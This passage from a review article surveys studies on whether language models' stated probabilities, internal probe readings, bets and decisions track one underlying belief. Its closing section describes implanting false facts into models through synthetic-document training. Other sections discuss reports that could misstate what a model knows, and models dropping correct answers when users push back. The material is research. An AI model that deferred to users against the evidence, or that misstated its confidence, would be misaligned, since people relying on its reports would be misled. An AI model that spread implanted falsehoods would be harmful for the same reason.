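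To test whether the models used these estimates, Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction the probe had learned. In the repeated games, this moved the model's play towards the intended strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the effect was roughly at chance. At least some of the information seems to affect what the models do, but not reliably.

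They also calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95% of the repeated games by choosing the best action given the probe's estimate. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play. This shows that the model played badly, but not necessarily that it failed to act on a belief. The probe estimated the opponent's strategy, which was easy to get from the prompt, and in many games the best action didn't depend on that strategy. If the four payoffs are independent random numbers, each action is equally likely to be better against either of the opponent's moves, so the same action is best against both in half of all games. A preference for actions labelled "A" explains some of the poor play.

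### Labels and model size

A probe's advantage is hard to interpret in any of these studies because the probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the model usually answers without any. A more accurate probe might reveal a belief that the model didn't report, or it might have learned to combine clues that the model never combined. Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT2-XL suggests one check, which is to use the same examples to improve the model's answers. Villuri and colleagues' adjusted threshold is a simpler version of this.

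These comparisons are also weak evidence about the strongest models. Ghosh and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and Villuri and colleagues used no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and outside researchers generally can't read the activations of closed models. Size seems to matter, since Villuri and colleagues' probe lost nearly all of its lead over the margin between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. But Sobotka and colleagues still found large gaps between probes and stated answers at 70 billion, on tasks where the model had to infer something it hadn't been told.

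## Do bets and decisions follow stated probabilities?

The most capable models bet and decide in line with the probabilities they state, and a single stated probability predicts most of such a model's choices. Weaker models often make choices that conflict with their stated probabilities. Researchers need only prompts and replies to compare the two, so they can test closed models that are more capable than most of those in the probe studies. But stated probabilities and bets are both written answers, so they may agree partly because the model produces them in the same way.

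Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Pal and colleagues checked whether each bet was on the side the model's confidence favoured. Yamin and colleagues tested whether any fixed preferences could explain a model's decisions, given its stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder tested whether one hidden degree of belief could predict both the stated probabilities and the decisions.

### Betting against a market price

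Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models. They measured confidence by asking the model for a number and by comparing the probabilities it assigned to "T" and "F" as its next token. For the open models, they also sampled 100 answers and counted how many matched the model's answer at temperature 0.

In the coin-toss warm-up described earlier, six of the seven models bet on the underpriced side every time, so most could turn a known probability into a sensible bet. Llama 3.1 8B's stakes, however, were off from the best stake by $33 to $50.

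In the main test, the models supplied the probabilities themselves. Pal and colleagues used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. A bet matched the model's belief if it was on "Yes" when the model's probability was above the market price and on "No" when it was below. No model's bets matched its beliefs on more than 79% of the questions, and several models, including the GPT models, bet against their own beliefs more often than not.

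The bet sizes were no better. When told to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, most models made bets that were further from the best bet than betting nothing. For example, if the best bet is $18 on "Yes", betting nothing misses it by $18, but betting $20 on "No" misses it by $38.

Some of these mismatches could be noise. Suppose a model's estimate varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 0.1. If its average estimate is 0.05 above the market price, a single estimate will be above the price about 69% of the time, and estimates from two conversations will fall on the same side of the price only 57% of the time. If the average is 0.2 above the price, they will fall on the same side 96% of the time. A match rate of 79% is therefore hard to judge without knowing how far the model's estimates were from the market prices.

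But noise of this kind would also make the bets inconsistent with one another. Pal and colleagues asked for each bet twice, once to maximize expected winnings and once to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, and the sides the models chose in the two versions correlated at about 0.9. They conclude that the models acted consistently, but not in line with their stated confidence.

The betting prompt may have caused part of this. The example prompt that Pal and colleagues print includes a worked case in which the trader backs "Yes" but none in which the trader backs "No", although their coin-toss prompt has both. A model that tended to copy the worked case would back "Yes" under both instructions, whatever it believed. The prompt also required a bet, so a model that agreed with the market still had to pick a side. A new study could fix both problems by choosing the side in the worked case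 at random and letting the model bet nothing.

### Looking up answers and standing by them

Pal and colleagues also tested two kinds of decision that come up in ordinary use. In one test, models answered 400 trivia questions and could call a search tool if they were unsure. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct. The researchers sorted the questions into ten equal groups by the model's confidence, then calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. A score of 1 means that the model searched less at every step up in confidence. This method doesn't require researchers to decide how unsure a model must be before it should search. Most scores were positive but well below 1. They were about zero for Mistral Small when confidence was measured by what the model stated, and for Llama when it was measured by token probabilities.

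In the other test, a user told the model its answer was wrong, and Pal and colleagues recorded whether the model kept that answer. A consistent model should keep the answers it is more confident in. The scores below are averages over questions about code, facts, graduate-level science and arithmetic.

| Model | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
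| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | Not tested |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

Llama's results depend heavily on how confidence is measured. On one set of factual questions, its score was 0.64 when confidence was measured from repeated answers and −0.89 when it was measured from token probabilities. A researcher using repeated answers would conclude that Llama defends the answers it has high confidence in, while one using token probabilities would conclude the opposite.

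These scores are also rough, because with only ten groups, a rank correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the effect, so a model that kept 49% of its least confident answers and 51% of its most confident ones could still score 1. A user's objection is evidence as well as pressure, so a model may have a good reason to change its answer.

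Pal and colleagues claim that good calibration did not predict consistency. Across the seven models, consistency correlated with calibration at only 0.17 on average, and with task accuracy at 0.51. Their claim is plausible, because a model could state perfectly calibrated probabilities and still choose its bets at random. But the correlations with calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69 across the tests, and with seven models even 0.69 could easily be due to chance. The study shows that researchers can't assume a well-calibrated model will act on its stated confidence, but it is too small to show that calibration and consistency are unrelated.

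Consistency averaged 0.61 for repeated answers, 0.47 for token probabilities and 0.36 for stated confidence. These averages are not directly comparable, because Pal and colleagues used repeated answers only in the user challenges and stated confidence only in the betting and search tests. Stated confidence may have averaged lowest only because betting and searching were harder. Repeated answers did have an advantage in the user challenges, since token probabilities averaged 0.41 on the same challenges and the same three open models.

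Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between confidence and action. The measures of confidence may be at fault, with none of them capturing the belief that the model acts on. Different measures gave different results, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the measures may be reasonable and the behaviour fragile, perhaps because the model has no fixed confidence that it uses for every decision. They think both explanations are probably true, but their data can't distinguish between them.

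### Could any preferences explain the decisions?

To say that a bet was wrong, Pal and colleagues had to assume that the model was pursuing the goal in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues avoid that assumption. Their two conditions, introduced earlier, must hold for any decision-maker whose preferences depend only on the action and the outcome, whatever those preferences are. One condition is that

*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*

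where *p* is the stated probability of disease, *a* is the decision, and *θ* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. It means that once we know the stated probability, the decision tells us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. A doctor sees the patient's symptoms but not the outcome, and if her preferences are fixed, the symptoms affect her decision only through her belief. Two patients with the same probability in her mind will therefore have the same chance of each decision, even if only one turns out to be ill. This still holds if she chooses somewhat randomly or dislikes losses, so caution can't excuse a failure.

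The other condition is that choices must move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With two actions, this means that the model treats more often as the probability increases. With three, an intermediate action can become more common and then less common again, so Yamin and colleagues require that the sum

*q*₁(*p*)*d*₁ + *q*₂(*p*)*d*₂ + *q*₃(*p*)*d*₃

never falls as *p* rises. Here *q* is how often the model chooses each action at a given stated probability, and *d* is how much better that action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy.

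Suppose *d* is 0 for a diagnosis of "healthy", 0.5 for declining to diagnose and 1 for a diagnosis of "ill".

| Stated probability | "Healthy" | Declines | "Ill" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Medium | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.45 |
| High | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |

The model declines most often in the middle, which is sensible, and the sum rises throughout. Nobody knows a model's values of *d*, so Yamin and colleagues search for the ones that make its choices look most consistent. This makes the test easy to pass, but a failure means no values of *d* would make the choices consistent.

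The study used four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic in infants, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. It collected probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. The table counts a task as "clearly informative" if adding the decision to the stated probability reliably improved predictions of the outcome.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the decision | Tasks where the decision was clearly informative | Tasks with strictly monotone choices |
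|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed a formal test of the first condition, but the size of the failures varied greatly. Adding the decision clearly improved predictions in only eight combinations, and for Llama on diabetes it cut the error by about 30%. Choices were strictly monotone in nine combinations. Another six were compatible with a weaker version of monotonicity, which allows choices to stay the same as the probability rises. Only Llama on fever violated monotonicity, and the violation was tiny.

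The 16 failures may mean that the models know more than they say, but imprecise reports would have the same effect. In the earlier example, a model gave each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease but recommended tests for only 50 of them. Suppose it believed, correctly, that the risk was 40% for half of the patients and 20% for the other half, but rounded both figures to 30%. If it recommended tests only for the higher-risk half, its decisions would contain information about the outcome that its stated probabilities lacked, even though it had concealed nothing on purpose.

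When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same request, the models' stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average, which is large enough to matter. Telling the models that their answers would be scored by squared error changed Llama's probabilities by about 0.22, roughly twice its normal variation, but had no such effect on the other models. Llama's large failures may therefore partly reflect an unreliable measure. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't help any of the models pass, which is unsurprising because recalibration only relabels the reports and can't restore information they left out.

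Passing both conditions would not prove the reports honest. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes exactly when some near-rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have produced the same data, but the model need not be that decision-maker. Suppose it deliberately halves every probability, saying 20% when it believes 40%. Its reports still contain all its information, since anyone could double them, and its choices still move in the right direction. If it treats patients whenever it believes the risk is above 40%, an observer will see it treat them whenever the stated risk is above 20%, and will infer that it considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the true ratio is 1.5.

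A more sophisticated model could also choose actions that match its false reports. Prompts with stated payoffs could expose the simple halving, but only if the model bases its choices on those payoffs.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Both of these studies compare decisions with a particular measure of confidence, so noise in that measure counts against the model. Smolin and Wilder treat the stated probability as one imperfect measure among several. They assume that each case has a hidden degree of belief *z*, and that

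stated probability ~ Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*)

logit *P*(model takes action *j*) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* logit(*z*), with *βⱼ* > 0

"~" means "is drawn from", and logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). The Beta distribution spreads the stated probabilities around *z*, and a larger *φ* makes the spread narrower. When *z* is 0.6 and *φ* is 23, the standard deviation is 0.1.

In the second equation, the model is equally likely to take or decline the action when logit(*z*) equals −*αⱼ*/*βⱼ*, and *βⱼ* controls how sharply its choices change around that point. Suppose that point is a belief of 20%. If *βⱼ* is 1, the model takes the action 31% of the time at a belief of 10% and 63% of the time at a belief of 30%. If *βⱼ* is 4, the percentages are 4% and 90%.

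The most important assumption is that the answers are independent once *z* is fixed, so a stated probability and a bet can be related only through *z*. If the model's answers depended on something different in each case, or on nothing consistent, this simple description would predict them badly.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average response. For every case, they collected 16 answers:

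- one numerical probability
- two multiple-choice judgments of likelihood
- one plain decision, such as whether to vote a player out
- twelve decisions with stated thresholds, costs or betting payoffs

They fitted the equations to most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. In capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Both figures were much lower for weaker models.

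A single stated probability did nearly as well as all the other answers together, recovering over 90% of their predictive performance above chance in the best models. For example, if the other answers together had a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone had 0.87, then with chance at 0.50 it would have recovered 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yamin and colleagues' results, because a stated probability that captures 90% of the useful information can still fail a test that requires it to capture everything. When Smolin and Wilder used *z* instead of the stated probability, only a slight connection remained between capable models' decisions and the outcome. They estimated *z* from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, which made this check somewhat easier to pass.

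Neither adding a second hidden number for each case nor allowing more flexible curves between *z* and the answers improved the predictions. In the most capable models, the equations also worked on kinds of decisions and subjects that weren't used to fit them. For instance, equations fitted to stated thresholds and costs predicted bets well. This is evidence against the view that a model learns a separate response to each kind of prompt.

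### Different thresholds for the same decision

A model's choices can be highly predictable and still contradict its stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis fits *α* and *β* separately for each kind of decision, so a model could get a perfect concordance even if it accepted bets only when its stated probability was above 50% and the payoffs implied a threshold of 20%. Correlations had the same problem with constant shifts in the Oslo example.

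They therefore also compared each fitted threshold with the one set by the prompt, using three versions that offered a bet, gave a cost ratio or stated the threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three versions, while those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B depended on the version. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that raising the penalty for wrong answers barely changed whether models answered or abstained.

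More recent experiments suggest that weaker models make two separate mistakes. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They first asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence and the penalty for each kind of wrong decision, then asked it to state a probability again and make a decision.

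When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply, compared with about half for random choices. The stated probabilities also shifted by 0.16 to 0.24 once the costs appeared, after adjustment for random variation. They should not have shifted, because the cost of treating a patient is not evidence about whether the patient is ill.

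Written reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% of decisions in three of the larger models, but it didn't reliably stop the probabilities from changing. A bet could therefore disagree with a stated probability because the payoffs changed the model's estimate, rather than because the model ignored it. Researchers can check for this by showing the model the bet and asking only for a probability. In Pal and colleagues' study, the same check would show whether seeing the market price changed the models' estimates.

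Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues also trained the models to keep their original probability and choose the action it implied. Both mistakes became less common, even on topics missing from the training data. But when the team described the payoffs in an entirely new way, the models trained to answer without reasoning still made the wrong choice 16% to 43% of the time, so they had partly learned to handle particular descriptions. In models trained this way, agreement between bets and stated probabilities is also weaker evidence of an underlying belief, because they were trained directly to produce that agreement.

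### What written answers have in common

Smolin and Wilder's results are the best evidence so far that stated probabilities and decisions reflect one thing in capable models, but that thing may not be belief. All 48 of their prompts, 16 in each domain, told the model to give its reasoning before answering. A model considering a bet on kidney disease may well write that the risk is about 15%, compare this with the betting threshold, and then accept or decline. Its bet would then be calculated from a probability it had just stated. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between two methods this similar would be closer to reliability than to validity.

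Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, but this rules out only some kinds of method variance. If the model had been unusually cautious about bets in some cases but not in others, a second number should have captured this. A reluctance to bet in every case would have changed *α*. But anything that pushed all 16 answers in the same direction would already be part of *z*, and extra hidden numbers could not separate it from belief.

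*z* may measure how ill a patient sounds. Age, weight and high blood pressure could each affect the model's stated probability, its screening decision and its bet, even if the model makes no single judgment about kidney disease that guides all three. Smolin and Wilder studied one trait in each domain, so they couldn't test for discriminant validity. To test for it in Werewolf, a researcher could also ask the model how likely the other players are to suspect Jamie, and offer it bets on how they will vote. If the model's answers and bets about Jamie's real role agreed better with one another than with those about the other players, *z* would be more likely to reflect a belief about the role.

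Shared accuracy is a smaller concern. The concordance figures combine patients who had the disease with patients who didn't, so some of the agreement must come from both measures being accurate. But these outcomes are hard to predict, and modest accuracy alone would produce much less agreement than this.

The most useful addition to Smolin and Wilder's study would be a measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes. They didn't use a probe, so their study can't show whether *z* corresponds to anything in the activations. They suggest using behaviour to decide what to look for there, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

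*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines probes, reports and actions. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Probes estimated the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each position, then calculated how much value it lost by not making the best move given the probes' estimate. This loss fell from 0.467 when the model moved without reasoning to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes also became less precise after reasoning. On positions missing from their training data, they identified the exact location 13.1% of the time, down from 34.8%.

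The results are only weak evidence that reasoning made the model's actions fit its belief better while making the belief vaguer, because the inferred values are very uncertain. On new positions, these values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two losses may not be on the same scale. The probes read the last few tokens of the reasoning, which may have been more about the chosen move than the current position.

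In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but still tried to move that way. A correct report therefore doesn't guarantee a matching action, though three examples don't show how common the problem is.

### Whose belief the answers measure

If a model reasons before answering, its answer may reflect the conclusion of that reasoning more than a belief it holds across conversations. In the branching experiment described earlier, which used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a given case. Smolin and Wilder had asked the models to reason without giving a number, so the later answers couldn't repeat one.

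In a study of the underlying model, the half of the variance that comes from differences in reasoning is noise. Averaging five answers that follow the same piece of reasoning doesn't remove this noise, so it reduces the total variance by only 40%, while averaging five answers that follow separate pieces reduces it by 80%. A researcher studying a single conversation wants to measure these differences, because they may show that two conversations have reached different conclusions.

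Smolin and Wilder found support for both ways of speaking. One answer predicted another better when both shared the same reasoning, but it usually had some predictive power even when they didn't. We would expect this if beliefs vary more between cases than between conversations about the same case. Suppose average beliefs vary across patients with a standard deviation of 0.25, and repeated answers about one patient vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. Even if the reasoning accounts for half of the variance in answers about one patient, it accounts for only about 7% of the total variance.

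However, the reasoning can have a much larger effect when it conflicts with the evidence. Okcu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a maze position with reasoning it had written about another position, where it had chosen a different move, and made it choose a move immediately. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for the position in the prompt. Mistaken reasoning could therefore easily cause the same error in both a probability and a bet, as described earlier.

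## Changing one thing and seeing which measures move

Okcu and colleagues ran an intervention when they gave a model its reasoning about the wrong maze position. In an intervention, the researcher changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, and records which measures move. Correlations across statements can't isolate one factor, because statements differ in familiarity and much else. But if the researcher takes the measures for the Oslo statement before and after changing the evidence, its familiarity stays about the same.

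A study needs some interventions that should change the model's belief and some that shouldn't. New evidence that Oslo is further north should raise all four measures, so it tests convergent validity. An instruction to lie about Oslo tests discriminant validity, because it should change what the model says but not the probe's output. It shouldn't change the model's bets either, if the prompt makes clear that they pay out on the real latitudes. A probe whose output never changed would pass the test with the lie, but the test with the evidence would catch it.

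Adding evidence to a prompt also adds words, which may affect a measure by themselves. One control is to compare "Oslo is at 59.9 degrees north and Stockholm at 59.3" with the same sentence with the numbers swapped. Both versions have the same words and length, so any difference in the measure should come from the change in meaning.

New evidence in the prompt could move each measure through a separate mechanism, as with the forecasts that Sarfati and colleagues studied. Changing the activations directly is a stricter test, because it adds no new sentence to the prompt that could affect each measure separately.

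### Steering a model's decision to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence in its answer controls its decision to give that answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. The study had four phases:

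1. The model chose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability it gave that choice as its next token, corrected for calibration. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked for its confidence as one of ten labels.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers changed Gemma's activations while it chose between answering and abstaining.
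4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

The confidence scores came from phase 1, before the models could abstain, so the decision to abstain couldn't have influenced them. In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Its confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic did.

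In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly: 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They subtracted the average activations for the weak group from those for the strong group, and added a small multiple of the difference to Gemma's activations on 500 new questions, a method called steering. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the new questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

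The steering clearly affected whether Gemma abstained, but it's less clear that it did so by changing Gemma's confidence. The researchers had chosen the two groups by the margin between answering and abstaining, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect a general tendency to pick the fifth option.

They also estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift of confidence away from abstaining and towards the four answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma used its confidence. But Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any of the four answers. The shift of confidence is a change in the margin between those probabilities, so it was bound to account for much of the effect. A cleaner test would steer the model without giving it the option to abstain, then ask how confident it is.

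Phase 4 changed the decision rule instead of the confidence. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, as they should, but they followed the thresholds only loosely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the thresholds left confidence essentially unchanged. However, they used confidence scores from phase 1, before the models had seen a threshold, so those scores couldn't show a change. The weaker models in the previous section did change their stated probabilities when the prompt mentioned costs, so the assumption that thresholds don't affect confidence needs its own test.

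### One state or two

Stated confidence and probability-based confidence correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the model. Stated confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for probability-based confidence. Yet in all four models, the two measures together predicted abstention better than either did alone.

A single kind of confidence, measured in two noisy ways, would also produce these results, so they don't show that a model has two kinds. Suppose abstention depends on a single hidden confidence, and each measure correlates with it at 0.6. The measures will then correlate with each other at 0.36. Each alone will explain 36% of the variation in the model's tendency to abstain, and the two together will explain 53%, because averaging them cancels some of their noise.

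Gemma's activations are evidence against this simple explanation. Kumaran and colleagues recorded them in phase 1, just before the model answered. A linear probe on them explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in probability-based confidence. Adding the activations to the probability-based measure explained another 27% of the variance in stated confidence, and adding them to stated confidence explained another 45% of the variance in the probability-based measure. Random noise in the later report wouldn't be predictable from earlier activations, so each measure must contain something systematic that the other lacks.

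Kumaran and colleagues interpret both measures as partial readouts of one richer internal state. But the activations at that point consist of thousands of numbers, so a probe could also predict both measures if two unrelated states were stored there. They also suggest that the state has one component tied to producing the answer and another tied to evaluating it, which is hard to distinguish from having two states.

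Steering could show whether the two measures reflect one state or two. If they reflect one, pushing the activations in the direction for stated confidence should also change the probability-based measure. If they reflect two, it should change only stated confidence and whatever depends on it. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, describes a later study by Kumaran in which steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often Gemma models abstained. That suggests stated confidence reflects something the model uses. To tell whether there is one state or two, researchers also need to know whether the probability-based measure changed.

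Either way, one number per question can't fully explain both measures in Gemma. Smolin and Wilder found that one number was enough for capable models, but all of their measures were written answers that followed written reasoning. Gemma answered without reasoning, and one of its two measures wasn't a written report.

### Four signals in the same conversation

Tran's own experiments varied what a user said after the model's first answer. Earlier research on pushback had usually combined a stance, such as "you're wrong", with an alternative answer, and Tran separated the two. The main test used Qwen2.5 7B and 200 trivia questions. After the first answer, the user asked again, agreed, or said the answer was wrong and gave either a wrong or a right alternative.

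Tran measured four signals before and after each message. The first was the model's stated confidence. The second was likelihood, the typical probability that the model gave to each token of its answer. The third was a linear probe, which Tran trained to predict whether first answers were correct and then left unchanged. The fourth was P(True), the probability that the model chose "true" when asked whether its own answer was true or false.

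| User's message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and supplies a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and supplies the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

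The answer the user supplied mattered much more than whether the user objected. When the user stated the right answer without objecting, 57 wrong answers became right, nearly as many as when the user also objected. When the user objected without suggesting an alternative, 71 right answers became wrong and only 12 wrong ones became right. The model may have deferred to the user without changing its belief. On two other sets of questions, most of the corrected answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama models copied the user's words.

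Stated confidence fell after every message, even when the model's accuracy rose from about 60% to 84.5%. The drop seems to have come from the conversation getting longer. P(True) hardly changed on average unless the user supplied a wrong answer, and it fell by 0.85 where the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Much of this pattern is specific to Qwen2.5 7B. In Phi-4, for example, stated confidence rose after all four messages.

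The four-signal comparison was exploratory. Tran had predicted in advance that stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but it fell. The test of Tran's other prediction, about the probe, was inconclusive.

### Wrong answers that the probe scored higher

The most surprising change in the probe's score was on 81 answers that were still wrong after the user asked again. The score rose by 0.38 on average, even though the probe was supposed to detect correct answers. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true.

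The probe's training may explain part of the rise. Tran had trained it on the first answers to these same questions, so it had learned to score those 81 answers close to zero, and almost any change in the activations would have raised the score. To test this explanation, Tran retrained the probe without the questions used to test it. The score still rose by 0.32 for Qwen2.5 7B and by 0.20 for Llama 3 8B.

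The result did not hold up on held-out questions in the other four models. The effect was close to zero in Qwen2 7B and negative in Mistral 7B and Phi-4. In Qwen2.5 14B, the score fell when the user asked again and rose when the user agreed. All four had shown a rise when Tran tested the probe on the questions it was trained on, so that test alone would have suggested that the finding was general.

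Even in Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's higher scores for the persistent errors are hard to interpret as growing confidence. When Tran later let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of those errors but only 62% of the questions it had kept answering correctly.

### Could four signals share one confidence?

Two measures can reflect the same confidence and still respond differently to an intervention, because the intervention may also affect one of them directly. Suppose that asking again raises the model's confidence by 0.05 but also makes it state numbers 0.15 lower than it otherwise would. Its stated confidence will fall by 0.10 while the other measures rise. Tran argues that if measures respond to different interventions and disagree about the same conversation, "they cannot both estimate a single latent conversational confidence". That would follow if nothing except confidence affected the measures.

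Comparing similar messages removes some of these separate influences. The two messages that object to the answer use the same templates and differ only in whether the alternative they supply is right. In the table, stated confidence is higher by 0.02 with the right alternative than with the wrong one, likelihood by 0.07, the probe by 0.20 and P(True) by 0.26. The signals that disagreed after each message agree on the direction of this difference, although the 0.02 difference in stated confidence could easily be chance.

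Shared accuracy could explain this agreement, because the model gave far more right answers when the user supplied them. The 81 questions that the model first got wrong avoid that problem, because it still got all of them wrong both when the user asked again and when the user supplied a wrong alternative. On these questions, the probe's score rose by 0.11 less when the user supplied the wrong alternative than when the user asked again, and P(True) was 0.18 lower. So the two measures still moved in the same direction relative to asking again.

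One shared confidence also makes a stricter prediction. Suppose each signal is a straight-line function of the confidence *z*:

signal *i* = *aᵢ* + *λᵢz* + noise

An intervention that changes *z* by *δ* then changes signal *i* by *λᵢδ* on average. The ratio of the changes in two signals is *λ*₁/*λ*₂, whatever the size of *δ*. If strong evidence moves the stated probability by 0.30 and the probe by 0.12, weaker evidence that moves the stated probability by 0.10 should move the probe by 0.04.

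*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) presents two formal tests of whether a single hidden factor can explain several measures in this causal way. One needs at least three measures, because it relies on estimates of their reliability. The other doesn't need those estimates or the extra assumptions behind them. If Tran's data failed such a test, it would mean that the messages don't affect the signals only through confidence, though the signals might still have a lot in common.

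Tran's results show that researchers can't swap one signal for another, since the same message can raise one and lower another. The signals could still share an underlying confidence. We can also learn little from these results about degree of belief, because every signal concerned the model's current answer. When the answer changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the scores before and after are about different statements. A study of belief should ask about the same statement throughout.

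### Teaching a model something false

Implanting a false fact is closer to an intervention on belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts ranged from news that could have been true, such as a golfer turning down a move to another league, to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

For each fact, one method used the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts. Another trained the model on 40,000 samples of ordinary web text and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true. A third edited specific model weights but performed poorly on nearly every test.

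Slocum and colleagues first checked whether the model used an implanted fact when nobody mentioned it. If the model believed that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should show when it wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. The model passed most of these tests whether the fact was implanted by prompting or by document training. With both methods, standard truth probes also usually labelled the implanted version true and the real one false, except on the most absurd facts.

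The methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the model. They told the model it had been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the fact, or had another model argue against it. The prompted model often stopped affirming the fact. The model trained on documents usually defended it, and longer reasoning made little difference in a test on Qwen3 32B. Even after document training, models defended absurd facts less reliably. One model used the cubic law of gravity in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

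Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted model never really believed the facts. The challenges are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the prompt was the model's only source for the claim about cakes, while its training data contained many recipes that contradicted it. A person with the same evidence would also abandon the claim on hearing that the source was unreliable. Likewise, resisting good arguments can be a sign of stubbornness as much as of belief.

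They also trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B, after implanting 20 false and 20 true facts. Including the true ones kept the probes from succeeding just by detecting which facts were implanted. The probes still classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false on subjects missing from their own training data. The exceptions were the most plausible falsehoods implanted with documents, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended.

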